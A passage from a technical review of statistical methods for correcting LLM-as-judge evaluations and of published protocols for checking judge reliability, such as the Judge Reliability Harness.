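Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse, with an interval that excluded the truth by a wide margin. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval also missed the true lead. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's.

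Fiedler recommends reporting that sum minus 1 for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

Separate human ratings for every model are expensive, so teams will want to reuse old ones. Jain and colleagues estimate a new model's share of valid feedback from 14 judges' verdicts and human labels for a few older models. With five labelled models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. The six models' true shares were mostly close together, so guessing the average of the other five, without any judge, would have been off by only about 2.3 points.

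Which method to use with old ratings depends on what has changed. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the only change is that the new model gives more good responses, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference gives the wrong answer in this case because it subtracts the judge's average error on the old model. If 30% of the old model's responses were good, the lenient judge overrated it by 40.5 points. The judge gives a new model with 60% good responses a score of 81%, so subtracting the old error produces an estimate of 40.5% instead of 60%.

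Correcting a judge's results cannot establish a right answer where people have none. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that some rule settles their disagreements, so the corrected result estimates what that rule would produce. In the Thai bar exam, comparing the judge with a strict examiner would give different error rates and corrected pass rates than comparing it with a lenient one, and both corrections could be statistically sound.

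Prediction-powered inference can partly avoid this problem by estimating the average share of raters who would pass a response, which doesn't require a single right verdict. But that average doesn't distinguish raters who find both verdicts reasonable from raters who disagree. Telling them apart requires response sets.

### Published protocols

Several groups have published procedures for checking judges, but each leaves out something important. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software of the same name from RAND.

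| | Norman and colleagues | Judge Reliability Harness | DeShong and colleagues | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Minimum checks before use | Stress tests with altered responses | Screening judges before experts rate anything | Reporting corrected results |
| Human ratings | From at least two benchmarks | From the benchmark, plus human review of the altered responses | Only in the last stage | From the models being evaluated |
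| Swapped order | Yes | No | No, since it marks responses one at a time | No |
| Repeated runs | At least three | Yes | Not required | Reported if used |
| Human baseline | No | No | Yes, in the last stage | No |
| Sensitivity and specificity | No | For agent transcripts | No | Yes |
| Correction of results | No | No | No | Yes |

Norman and colleagues' protocol is the easiest to adopt. It requires reporting Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside exact match, testing for position bias, running the judge at least three times, and using two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. A very consistent judge must also have a position bias below 0.10. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places, would be a safer test. GPT-4o-mini's position bias is only 0.047, but its flip rate on MT-Bench was 12.7%. A more serious gap is that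 a judge can pass every step even if no one has rated any responses from its intended use.

The Judge Reliability Harness takes responses from the user's own benchmark and alters them. Some changes should reverse the judge's verdict, such as rewriting a good response so that it violates the rubric. Others should not change it, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or making the response longer or shorter without changing its content. The harness can also generate responses aimed at each level of a scale, including the middle levels that simple controls miss. People can accept, edit or reject each altered item. This review proved necessary for transcripts of AI agents at work, where reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 that a model had altered to break the rules.

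Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. They conclude that formatting changes affect judges more than paraphrasing does, but the evidence is weak. Most tests used about ten responses, so a score of 70% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. On a set of student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges averaged 35%, 52.5% and 40% on the three formatting tests. They averaged 37.5% on the repeat test, where nothing had changed, so formatting may have caused few of the failures. Subtracting the changes that occur on repetition, as Lukassen and colleagues do, would give a clearer estimate of formatting's effect.

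To save experts' time, DeShong and colleagues' pipeline compares cheap local judges with two commercial ones. It keeps a local judge if its agreement with the commercial judges is statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. A small sample makes this test easier to pass, because wide intervals hide real differences. The two commercial judges may also share the same mistakes. In the trial, the checks found cut-off responses from one of the tested models and reports of invented facts from one commercial judge that no other judge supported. Dental hygiene experts have not yet carried out the last stage, in which they grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores.
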